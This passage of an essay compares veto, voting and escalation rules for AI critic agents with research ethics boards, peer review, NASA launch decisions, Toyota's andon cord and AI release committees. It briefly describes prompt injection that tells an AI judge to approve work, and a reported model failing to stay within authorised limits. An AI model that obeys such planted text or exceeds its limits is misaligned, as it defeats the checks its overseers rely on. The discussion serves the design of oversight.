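In that case 14 sites approved the study, so the board that refused kept only its own site out. A veto that covers one site protects that site's patients but does not settle whether the study should happen. *A Blueprint for the Conduct of Large, Multisite Trials in Telemedicine* describes the later policy of the National Institutes of Health, under which one board reviews a trial for all its sites. This removes the contradictions and much of the paperwork, but if that board misses something, the mistake affects every site.

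### Delay is easier to measure than protection

Plenty of evidence shows that board review takes up staff time and delays research. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) tracked one observational study at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. Staff spent about 4,680 hours over 19 months on board review alone. One site exempted the study from review even though the study did not qualify. *IRB challenges in multisite studies* cites a national study that multiple ethics reviews delayed by six to eight months.

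Some of this delay occurs before boards receive an application. In the study that Patel and colleagues followed, approval took 14 days on average, but the local investigators had already taken 45 days to submit their applications. The investigators may have been slow because the rules were unclear, in which case the review system would still be responsible for that delay.

*The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* describes a study in which nine sites exchanged over 15,000 pages without substantially changing the study's essential procedures. It concludes that the process had "no discernible impact on human subjects protection". This is good evidence of waste in low-risk research but weak evidence about boards in general, because an observational study gives a board little harm to prevent.

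Most evidence on whether review boards protect participants concerns what the boards discuss. Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at 10 medical institutions. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* reports that the panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. But half the reviews did not compare risks with benefits, and 21% of reviews of studies with more than minimal risk did not address ways to reduce that risk. Members may have considered these matters while reading and found nothing to raise, but the panels seem to have paid most attention to the consent form.

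An audit of approved research comes closer to measuring false acceptances. In the 1990s a federal advisory committee sampled 125 studies that government departments had approved and funded, and rated each from 1 (no ethical concerns) to 5 (serious concerns). It rated 14% a 4 or a 5, all of which carried more than minimal risk. The audit covers the whole approval system, not just the boards, and it cannot show how many worse studies the boards had stopped or improved.

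In the 1970s survey, between 96% and 99% of each group, researchers as well as board members, agreed that review had protected subjects at least to some extent. This is some evidence that review works, especially coming from the researchers who had to put up with it, but the survey measured opinion and did not count injuries avoided.

GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that the federal government had done little to measure how well review boards protect research subjects. The Department of Health and Human Services oversees about 2,300 boards, and one of its agencies aims for only three or four routine inspections a year. At that rate, inspecting them all would take more than 500 years. The inspections check whether boards follow the rules, not whether subjects are safer. GAO recommended that the two responsible agencies bring people together to examine ways of measuring effectiveness.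 A federal advisory committee spent much of a meeting on this recommendation, according to PRIM&R (2023), an association for research ethics.

There is good evidence that review boards cause delay and disagree with each other, but hardly any on how much harm they prevent. Measuring that cleanly would require comparing reviewed studies with similar unreviewed ones, which the regulations mostly prohibit. The designer of an AI team can make the equivalent comparison by running the same task with and without the critic.

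### Advisers who see the results

A review board judges a study mainly by its plan. Once a clinical trial is running, a *data monitoring committee* may follow the results. This is a small group of doctors and statisticians who are independent of the sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial. The committee periodically compares how patients on each treatment are doing and recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. The sponsor usually makes the decision, so the committee has less formal power than a review board.

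In practice, the committee's advice is hard to ignore. The sponsor normally does not see how the treatments compare while the trial is running, because knowing could bias how it runs the trial, so it has little basis for disagreeing. The committee's charter also often sets out in advance how large a difference would justify stopping. If a sponsor carried on despite a safety warning, the review board could suspend its approval and the FDA could order a halt.

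The committee can also take a concern to those outsiders. In March 2021, the committee monitoring AstraZeneca's American trial of its COVID-19 vaccine warned the company and federal health agencies that a press release might have used outdated data. One of the agencies made the concern public, and within days the company lowered its efficacy figure from 79% to 76%.

An advisory critic agent could have the same kind of influence if it runs tests whose results the producer cannot see and a person receives its warnings directly. A critic whose comments go only to a manager agent with access to the same files has neither advantage.

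### Two committees, one paper

Review boards rarely judge the same study twice, so it is hard to tell how much a verdict depends on who attended. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, measured this for their own committees in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees, each with its own reviewers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

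| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged by both committees | 166 | 882 |
| Split verdicts | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Split verdicts expected from random choice | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers the other committee rejected | about half | about half |

The committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. Even random decisions would have agreed on most papers, since each committee rejected more than seven in ten. The share of one committee's accepted papers that the other would also accept is therefore more informative, but it is uncertain for 2014, for which Cortes and Lawrence put it between about 38% and 64%.

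Being more selective did not make the committees agree more. In 2021 they picked 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for special presentation, and only three were on both lists. The two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each was unanimous. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethics review, which is the closest parallel to the work of a review board. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with three in common.

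Many of the split verdicts were on borderline papers. In a later survey about these verdicts, 48% of the senior reviewers who responded thought the paper could have gone either way. In other cases, only one committee had found a real fault, such as an incorrect proof.

The organisers accepted a split paper if either committee recommended it, unless the other had found a "fatal flaw". This rule gave papers a second chance but kept a narrow veto. Only four papers were rejected for a fatal flaw. In two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the papers were accepted on conditions that both committees had set. Most of the refusals therefore did not rest on an objection that the organisers considered decisive.

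Reviewers differ partly because each one notices different things. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used language models to split the public reviews of 298 accepted papers from the 2021 experiment into separate points. Only about a third of the reviewers' points also came up in the other committee. Within the combined reviews of a paper, 81% of the issues were raised by only one reviewer, so a rule that ignored any issue without a second supporter would have discarded them.

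The reviewers are complementary, which seems to favour vetoes, but many of their objections were wrong. A model checked the concrete points raised about 101 of the papers and judged that the paper itself refuted 18% of them. The true rate may be lower, because the model read the final versions, to which authors could have added material that the reviewers had correctly said was missing. Points that both committees raised were refuted about as often as the rest, so agreement did not help to separate good objections from bad ones. On this evidence, giving every critic a veto would catch more real faults but also block a good deal of work over faults that don't exist.

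The rate of disagreement seems fairly stable. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used simulated committees to estimate it for ICLR, another machine-learning conference, from the scores of about 36,000 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025. The estimate is 20–25%, with no robust trend. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment with four reviewers per paper, it somewhat overstated the committees' consistency.

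*APRES* (2026), a study of a system that revises and evaluates papers, found that committees of language models could be significantly more consistent than human ones. But Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers based on how many references they had would agree perfectly and still be wrong.

### The good work that a veto loses

Opponents of review boards argue that the boards are held accountable for only one kind of mistake. Approving a study that injures someone may lead to an investigation and a lawsuit, but when a board blocks or discourages a study that would have led to a better treatment, the patients who would have benefited never find out. Suppose that wrongly approving a study does ten times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one, but the board feels only a tenth of the harm from wrong rejections. It will then act as though the ratio were a hundred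 to one, and demand far more caution than is justified.

The conference organisers could check what happened to the papers they rejected. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, and found that 427 had appeared in other venues. One had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Reviewers' quality scores had no significant correlation with later citations among accepted papers, and a weak correlation among rejected ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the process was good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but review boards lack even that for the studies they refuse, because a study that never ran has no results to cite.

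Defenders accept that the boards are imperfect. In *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit*, one of them replies that every study still needs independent people to think about its difficult questions, and asks who else would do it. Researchers are poor candidates because they gain from the study while the subjects bear the risk. A refused study can also return in a better form, as most of the deferred ones did at the teaching hospital, but some injuries are permanent. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* (Silberman and Kahn, 2011) reports that many researchers strongly support the need for review but object to burdens that add no protection.

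This is a convincing defence of giving the veto to someone independent, but it doesn't address the complaint that nobody counts the good work lost. Even when κ is high, the designer needs to count that work, because choosing a rule requires both error rates. A board would need months of its members' time to re-evaluate a sample of refused studies. A second panel of critic agents can review a sample of rejected drafts in minutes, though a person may still have to decide which panel was right.

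## What safety authorities and stop rights show about using a veto

A research review board can take weeks to decide whether to refuse a proposal. Engineers before a launch, workers on an assembly line and pilots on approach often have minutes or less, and stopping causes immediate delay or lost output. Their experience therefore shows more about how a veto works under pressure.

### The Challenger launch decision

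The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of the booster rockets on a very cold morning. The night before, Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had recommended against launching.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the night before the launch from testimony. NASA's rules required each contractor to certify in writing that its part of the shuttle was ready, after which three levels of NASA management had to approve the launch. Everyone had already signed when the forecast turned cold. On a conference call that evening, engineers from the contractor Thiokol said that hot gas had leaked past a seal during the coldest previous launch, at 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Their vice president,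 Robert Lund, recommended not flying below that temperature.

NASA's George Hardy said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. At that point Thiokol had a veto in practice and had used it.

Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk among themselves, and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they realised nobody was listening. Lund's superior told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and the company then recommended launching.

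NASA never had to overrule the veto, because Thiokol withdrew it. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at NASA's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, denied directing Thiokol to reconsider. Either way, the engineers who had found the problem did not control the company's decision. A team of AI agents would have the same weakness if a critic reported to a manager agent that could change the critic's rejection to an approval before passing it on.

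Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its rocket was ready to fly. That evening the company had to try to prove instead that the rocket would fail, and it couldn't. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such a proof was impossible because most of the seals did not fail, so a proof that they all would have failed would have been wrong.

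Thiokol acknowledged in its final recommendation that the data were inconclusive. Inconclusive data stop a launch if the contractor has to prove it is safe, but not if the objector has to prove it is dangerous. The engineers lost their case when the burden of proof shifted to them, although their evidence had not changed.

The managers had arguments for launching. Soot had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75 degrees, which weakened the link with cold, and Boisjoly could not put a number on the danger. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), argues that each flight that survived seal damage had made the damage seem more normal, so the managers were not knowingly gambling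 with lives. Her account explains why reasonable people might have dismissed the warning, but it also suggests that past success was a poor reason to shift the burden of proof.

The objection also stayed at a low level of management. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, told the Rogers Commission that he had decided not to take it higher. At about 11.30 that night, Mulloy telephoned the next level up to warn that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but did not mention the seals. Four senior officials testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. One of them, the launch director, said he would not have launched if he had known.

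NASA had an earlier failure of the same kind. After seal damage in 1985, it placed a formal constraint on later launches, which should have stopped them until someone dealt with the problem. Mulloy imposed the constraint and then waived it six times in a row before Challenger, and top management did not know about the constraint or the waivers. A block gives little protection if one person can impose and lift it alone.

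### An authority outside the schedule

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another crew of seven. Foam had struck the wing during launch. Engineers wanted the wing photographed while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue this. Once again, the engineers had to argue that the shuttle was unsafe.

After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission criticised a "silent safety" system that lacked staff, independence and authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) expected to find a far more vigorous safety system 17 years later, but described the shuttle programme's safety culture as struggling to hold together the remains of a once robust system.

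Its main remedy was an independent technical authority for the shuttle. According to the recommendation, reprinted by Spaceflight Now, this body would set technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Only the authority could waive a technical standard, which would have taken that power away from someone in Mulloy's position. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost", as quoted in NASA's own history of the accident.

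The board wanted this separation because every stop makes it harder for the person responsible for a deadline to meet it. An AI team can have the same conflict if a manager agent's instructions reward it for finishing on time and let it dismiss a critic's objection.

NASA built a broader system. Its *Technical Authority FAQs* describe three technical authorities, for engineering, safety, and health, which carry out the board's recommendation across the agency's programmes. NASA's *General FAQs* explain that the authorities belong to a separate chain of command from the project managers. The two chains meet only at the Administrator, the head of the agency.

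The separation isn't complete in practice. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* repeats the principle that nobody may grade their own work, but it also describes cases in which the project manager must agree to the engineering authority's appointment. That authority can also be the project's systems engineering manager. Someone inside the project knows the hardware better than an outsider, but requiring the manager's agreement gives the manager some say over who may object.

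NASA also has a procedure, called "Dissenting Opinion" until 2020 and now "Formal Dissent", for anyone who disagrees with a decision. Under NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, the dissenter judges whether an issue is important enough, though "I would prefer" is not a sufficient reason. The dissenter must tell the decision maker that the dissent is formal. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* then requires both sides to take part as the issue goes to the next level of management. The manager there records a decision, which goes to the dissenter and into the project's files. A dissenter who is still unhappy can appeal, level by level, as far as the Administrator.

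This is a right to escalate, not a veto. It would have helped in 1986, because Boisjoly could have taken the matter above Reinartz without anyone's permission. But NASA's requirements for managing space projects call for disputes to be resolved before the action only "whenever possible". They let a project manager proceed at risk while a dispute with a technical authority continues, if people at higher levels know. When the disputed action is a launch, an appeal that arrives afterwards is useless because the launch can't be undone.

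### What happened with Starliner

In June 2024, two astronauts flew to the International Space Station in Boeing's new Starliner capsule, and five of its thrusters failed on the way. Four recovered, and the capsule docked. NASA and Boeing then argued for weeks about whether the crew could safely return to Earth in it.

NASA published an independent investigation in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that some people involved felt NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Lund had described the same reversal 40 years earlier. Some of the 66 interviewees thought optimistic managers were lobbying instead of analysing. One compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill". Roberto (2026), who had studied the Columbia disaster, highlights the investigators' finding that leaders at NASA and Boeing had communicated "a posture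 of risk acceptance", which divided the team.

NASA had accepted the thruster risk before the flight without resolving it, partly because it wanted two companies able to carry crews. According to Aerospace America, the investigators found that NASA sometimes let this goal override technical concerns.

The objectors did prevail on the return. NASA brought the capsule home empty, and on the way down a different thruster failed, leaving no backup on one axis of control. Losing one more thruster would have killed a crew. The capsule landed safely, so the decision turned out not to be necessary, but it was a good one given how little margin remained.

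The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, NASA's outside safety advisers, also faulted NASA for never declaring the thruster failures a mishap or a close call during the mission. According to The Space Review, a panel member said that a prompt declaration would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide. In its annual report, the panel now asks NASA to require timely declarations. A designer should write down which events transfer a decision to someone else, because the people in a dispute may not agree that it has become serious.

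The same report sets out four conditions for a technical authority, which Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) lists as independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, adequate resources and sustained support from leaders. The panel worries most about the last two, given staff losses, uncertain budgets and changes of leadership. In May 2026 NASA made its associate administrator the agency's chief engineer, according to ExecutiveGov. The directorates that run missions now report to the Administrator instead of to him, which keeps some distance between running missions and the chief engineer's role, but it is too early to tell how the change will affect engineers who object.

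### The andon cord

On a Toyota assembly line, any worker who finds a fault can pull a cord above the workstation. Pulling it lights up the station's number on a board called an *andon*, plays a tune and summons the team leader, but does not immediately stop the line.

The car keeps moving while the leader comes to look. If the two of them can fix the fault before the car reaches the end of the station, the leader pulls the cord again to cancel the alarm, and the line never stops. If they can't, that section of the line stops automatically when the car reaches that point. Each car spends about a minute at a station, so the leader has less than that to respond. Small stocks of cars between sections let the rest of the factory keep working for a while.

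Kazuhiro Mishina, in a 1992 Harvard Business School case about Toyota's plant in Kentucky, reported that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line. Most pulls therefore brought help without stopping the line. Workers would presumably pull the cord much less often if every pull stopped it.

The andon cord gives workers a local veto that quickly escalates to a leader. If the leader is busy, slow or undecided, the line stops. Silence had the opposite effect on the night before the Challenger launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed with Thiokol's new recommendation, nobody spoke, and the launch went ahead.

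Such a rule is easy to apply in a car factory. Workers can usually see the fault, and a stop lasts minutes, so a false alarm does little harm compared with a defect buried under later parts. The rule also suits many teams of AI agents that revise drafts. A critic could flag a problem while other agents continue work that doesn't depend on the disputed part, which would be blocked automatically if nobody resolved the problem in time. The rule works less well for steps that can't be undone, such as sending a payment, which would have to wait until the dispute is over.

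Installing a cord that stops the production line does not mean that people will use it. Former workers at General Motors' plant in Fremont, California, told the radio programme *This American Life* in 2010 that the line had never been allowed to stop, even when cars were being built wrong. GM closed the plant in 1982. Two years later it reopened as a joint venture with Toyota, rehired many of the same workers and gave them the cord, and its cars were soon among the best that GM sold. Training, teamwork and job security also changed, so the cord does not explain all of the improvement, but the workforce evidently had not been what prevented the plant from building good cars.

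### Authority in the cockpit

An airliner's captain has final authority over the flight. The first officer monitors the captain and is supposed to point out mistakes, but for a long time had no clear power to stop them.

In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board published *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers, 1978 through 1990*. It covered 37 accidents and identified 302 crew errors. Of these, 70 were failures to monitor or challenge someone else's error, and they occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. Only procedural errors, at 73, were more common.

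The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually take turns. So the first officer was usually the one who should have spoken up. A first officer's mistake seems easier to correct, because the captain is watching and has the authority to take over. Captains may also choose to fly the more difficult approaches themselves, which would explain some of the difference.

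Where the board had the information, 73% of the accidents happened on the crew's first day together, and 44% on their first flight. It is hard to say how much danger a new crew adds without knowing how many uneventful flights also have one. The study also looked only at accidents, so it leaves out any challenge that prevented one.

An older experiment avoids this problem by planting the error. *Dyads and Triads at 35,000 Feet* (1984), by the psychologist Clayton Foushee, describes a 1971 study in which captains in a flight simulator subtly pretended to become incapacitated during the final approach. About a quarter of the simulated flights hit the ground because no one took control in time.

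Airlines responded with *crew resource management*, training that teaches first officers to challenge captains and captains to listen. Many also adopted a two-challenge rule. If the pilot who is flying does not respond properly to two challenges, the other pilot takes control. This gives the first officer a conditional override, which suits flight because the crew cannot just stop.

Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published evaluations of the training in *Team Training in the Skies* (2001). They found that participants generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently in simulators, but could not determine whether it made flying safer. A 2008 meta-analysis by Paul O'Connor and colleagues likewise found large effects on attitudes and behaviour, but too few studies of accidents or other outcomes to draw a conclusion about them. Airline accidents are so rare that a single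 airline would have to wait decades to see a difference. Aircraft also acquired better warning systems as the training spread, which makes its effect on safety hard to isolate.

The nearest thing pilots have to an andon cord is the go-around, in which they abandon a landing and try again. Most airlines require one if the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly aligned below a certain height, and many let either pilot call for it. The rule is clear, and airlines promise not to punish anyone for following it. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that crews abandon only about 3% of the approaches that meet these conditions. Nearly all of the others end without an accident, so pilots probably come to think the rule is too strict, much as the shuttle's managers were reassured when the seals survived. Agents that receive feedback only on whether a job finished could learn the same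 lesson. Comparing how often a critic should have blocked something with how often it did would reveal the problem early.

### Can extra safeguards make things worse?

The political scientist Scott Sagan studied accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). His article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) gives three reasons why adding safeguards can make a system less safe.

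An added part can itself cause an accident or disable several safeguards at once. In 1966, one of the metal plates that engineers had added as a safety measure to the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, causing some of the fuel to melt.

People can also work less carefully when they know that others are checking. Suppose one inspector misses 10% of faults. If a second inspector is equally careful and their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both. But if each relaxes and misses 35%, about 12% get past both, which is more than one careful inspector would miss alone. Adding the second inspector does harm once each misses more than about 32%. A designer can check whether critic agents behave like this by running the same critic with and without a mention of other reviewers in its prompt.

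Finally, a backup can encourage people to take more risk, and Challenger fits this argument well. The managers who reversed Thiokol's recommendation reasoned that a secondary seal would hold if the main seal failed to close in time. But NASA had listed the joint since 1982 as a part without a reliable backup. A producer agent, or the person responsible for it, might similarly accept a riskier draft, assuming the critics will catch any problems.

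Researchers who study *high-reliability organisations*, which run dangerous operations with very few accidents, take a more hopeful view. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts spent time on American aircraft carriers for *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). They found overlapping checks everywhere and constant communication between the people doing them. Even junior sailors could halt a landing if they saw something wrong. In one frequently told case, a seaman reported losing a tool on the deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. Aircraft in the air had to divert to bases on land while the crew searched for it. The next day, there was a ceremony on the ship to congratulate him.

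In *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994), his reply to Sagan's book, La Porte objected that his group had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident. They had described what unusually reliable organisations do, without promising that copying them would be enough. Sagan accepts some redundancy, but he criticises designers for counting the protection a new safeguard offers while ignoring how it changes the rest of the system.

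The evidence on both sides consists mostly of case studies. Sagan looked for hidden failures and found a disturbing number, while the carrier researchers chose organisations with good records. Neither approach can show how often an extra check helps. The carrier studies do suggest what makes overlapping checks worth having. Crews trained continually, and an unnecessary stop did not count against the person who called it. By contrast, Starliner's engineers had a formal right to dissent but found it exhausting to use.

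### Who can stop an AI release

AI developers have safety committees, some of which can delay the release of a new model. Developers usually state in their documents who holds this power, but they seldom describe how anyone has used it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes a Safety Advisory Group of employees who assess dangerous capabilities and recommend safeguards. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can approve or reject their recommendations. The group therefore has no veto, and its members depend on the people they advise for their positions. The board can override the leadership's decision.

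The other layer is the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns. The arrangement became firmer in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure on certain conditions. The committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the company, and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's board. This resembles the separation that the Columbia board wanted, although other committee members are also company directors.

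In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could request delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell a committee that never has reason to object from one that is afraid to.

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were adequate. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. The officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, a company founder who had the standing to resist pressure but also a large interest in the company's success. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025,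 internal councils approve plans for handling dangerous capabilities, but the framework does not set out how their members vote.

A committee can't veto a decision that never reaches it. As with Challenger, the people who could have refused were not asked when Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some users in India in late 2022. Microsoft confirmed to *The New York Times* in 2024 that it had run the test before the safety board it shared with OpenAI approved it.

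The public decisions mostly show management being cautious. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make dangerous weapons. It had not established that the model was dangerous, so the burden was on proving safety, as Thiokol's engineers would have wanted. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of a publicly downloadable model to allow more safety tests, and OpenAI released it in August.

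A more striking case came in September 2026. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a report that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The decision shows that test results can stop a major release at OpenAI even when it is already planned. It is weaker evidence of the committee's power, because management may also have wanted to stop. A veto matters most when the committee and management disagree, and no company has published a case in which its safety committee blocked a release that management wanted.

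Board committees may soon become more common. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The committees will be easier to judge if companies publish how often the committees refuse a release and how management responds.

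## Setting up a vote, and how shared errors limit it

Votes among AI critics are easier to study than votes on a company's safety committee. A researcher can show dozens of models the same cases, each with a known right answer, and count their verdicts under any voting rule. Voting helps in most of these experiments, but by less than formulas that assume independent errors predict, because AI models often make the same mistakes.

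### Separate verdicts and a count

In the simplest design, each critic receives the work in its own conversation and can't see what the others decided. It replies in a fixed form, such as the single word "approve" or "reject", and a short program counts the replies.

Naik's three validators worked this way in 2024, and the Isotopes paper contrasted its veto with their system and one other. Before any checking, 73.1% of the exam questions were right. When two validators had to agree, 93.9% of the approved questions were right. Adding the third raised this only to the 95.6% reported earlier, a gain small enough to be chance. Naik used multiple-choice questions because models restate longer text so differently that a program can't tell whether they agree.

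Each pair of validators gave the same answer 86% to 90% of the time. Naik took this as a sign that they were similar enough to be useful but independent enough to catch one another's errors. Agreement rates can't show that independence. Two accurate models agree often just by being right, so a designer needs to know how often both validators are wrong on the same question.

*Majority Rules* (Kamen and Kamen, 2025) describes the other system, which combined several models to sort text into categories. They report an F1-score up to 65% higher than that of the strongest single model. The F1-score combines the share of assigned categories that are correct with the share of correct categories that the system finds. According to Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, the test covered ten models and 8,660 texts that people had labelled. Single models often assigned too many categories. A vote suits this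 problem because a wrong category assigned by only one model gets no further support. But the 65% is the best case, and sorting text is a different task from finding an error in finished work.

A vote can also make manipulation harder. A document may contain hidden text that tells an AI judge to approve it, a trick known as *prompt injection*. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if more than half the judges share a verdict, and each of them would keep it under every alteration of the input within some limit, the majority verdict can't change under those alterations either. In its experiments, committees were more robust than single judges. The proof doesn't apply when a trick fools most of the judges.

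### Weighting the verdicts

A plain vote count gives every critic equal weight. If the designer has measured each critic's error rates, the system can instead calculate how likely the work is to be good, given which critics approved it and which rejected it.

If critics err independently, the system only has to multiply the ratios from Sah's formula, which measure how much each approval or rejection counts. It releases the work if the product is greater than κ, the cost-weighted odds that the work is bad.

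Suppose two critics each approve 90% of good work and 30% of bad work, as in the earlier example, while a third, better critic approves 95% of good work and 10% of bad work. An approval from an ordinary critic still counts as 3 and a rejection as 1/7. An approval from the better critic counts as 9.5 (0.95 ÷ 0.10) and a rejection as about 0.056 (0.05 ÷ 0.90).

| Better critic | Ordinary critics | Product |
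|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Both approve | 0.5 |
| Approves | Both reject | 0.19 |
| Approves | One approves, one rejects | 4.1 |

If κ is 1, the better critic can block the work alone but needs one other critic's vote to pass it. This is the same rule as the weighted vote with a threshold of 4 out of 5, described at the start, although here nobody intended to give anyone a veto. If κ falls below 0.5, the two ordinary critics can outvote the better one.

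Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, study how to choose models for a panel whose verdicts are pooled by probability. They prove that if models err independently, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate ones. When models share errors, a weaker model can add more to the panel than a stronger one whose verdicts are redundant. In their example, four models from four developers answered a medical question about nerve cells correctly, while a panel of stronger GPT models got it wrong. Average accuracy was 72% for the first panel and 81% for the second.

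A single hand-picked question is weak evidence, but Turkmen and colleagues also tested a method that builds a panel one model at a time, adding whichever model contributes the most new information. On two sets of exam questions and a set of film reviews, this method did better than picking the most accurate models.

### Discussion until the agents agree

Agents can also talk before they decide. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of ending the discussion while keeping everything else the same. Three agents with different expert personas, all running on the same Llama 3 model, took turns discussing a question.

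Under the three consensus protocols, each agent states whether it agrees with the previous message, and the discussion ends when more than half, more than 66%, or all of them agree, depending on the protocol. Under the four voting protocols, the agents talk for three rounds and then vote on the answers proposed. These protocols differ in whether agents cast a single vote, rank the answers, approve as many as they like, or divide 25 points among them. If the vote is tied, the agents discuss for another round and vote again.

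The table gives the average scores with the smaller Llama model. The voting column leaves out approval voting, which failed to produce a decision 59% of the time because the agents tended to approve everything.

| Task | One agent, reasoning step by step | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
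| GPQA (specialist science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus works better on knowledge tasks and voting on reasoning tasks, where voting led by 13.2% on average. Nearly all of that lead comes from the murder mysteries and the reading task, since the two methods tied on StrategyQA. They suggest that voting preserves several lines of reasoning, while consensus makes the agents check one answer repeatedly.

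Some of the smaller differences are probably chance. With three agents, "more than half" and "more than 66%" should both require two votes if the program applies them literally, yet their scores differ by up to 3.5 points.

Requiring everyone to agree made little difference either. Unanimous and majority consensus scored within about two points of each other on every task. This may be because the agents agreed so quickly, after 1.4 rounds on average, that the power to veto seldom mattered. The exception was the questions in SQuAD 2.0 that the text doesn't answer, where the stricter consensus rules did better. This is relevant to checking work because an agent that refuses to agree is useful when the right response is to give no answer.

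More discussion before the vote slightly lowered accuracy on StrategyQA, while more agents slightly raised it. Having each agent draft its own answer before reading the others' improved results by up to 3.3%, and a method that further restricted communication improved them by up to 7.4%. These results suggest collecting verdicts before any discussion. However, the agents were answering questions, and critics judging someone else's work may behave differently, as may models much stronger than Llama 3.

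### Calling a third judge only on disagreement

Two judges are often enough to decide a case. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a design for medical diagnosis and similar decisions. A person and a machine first judge the case separately. If they agree, their verdict stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

Let *p<sub>H</sub>* be the chance that a person is right and *p<sub>M</sub>* the chance that the machine is. The final verdict is right if both initial judges are right, or if exactly one of them is and the second person is too. With independent errors, the accuracy is

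$$p_H\,p_M+p_H^2\,(1-p_M)+(1-p_H)\,p_M\,p_H$$

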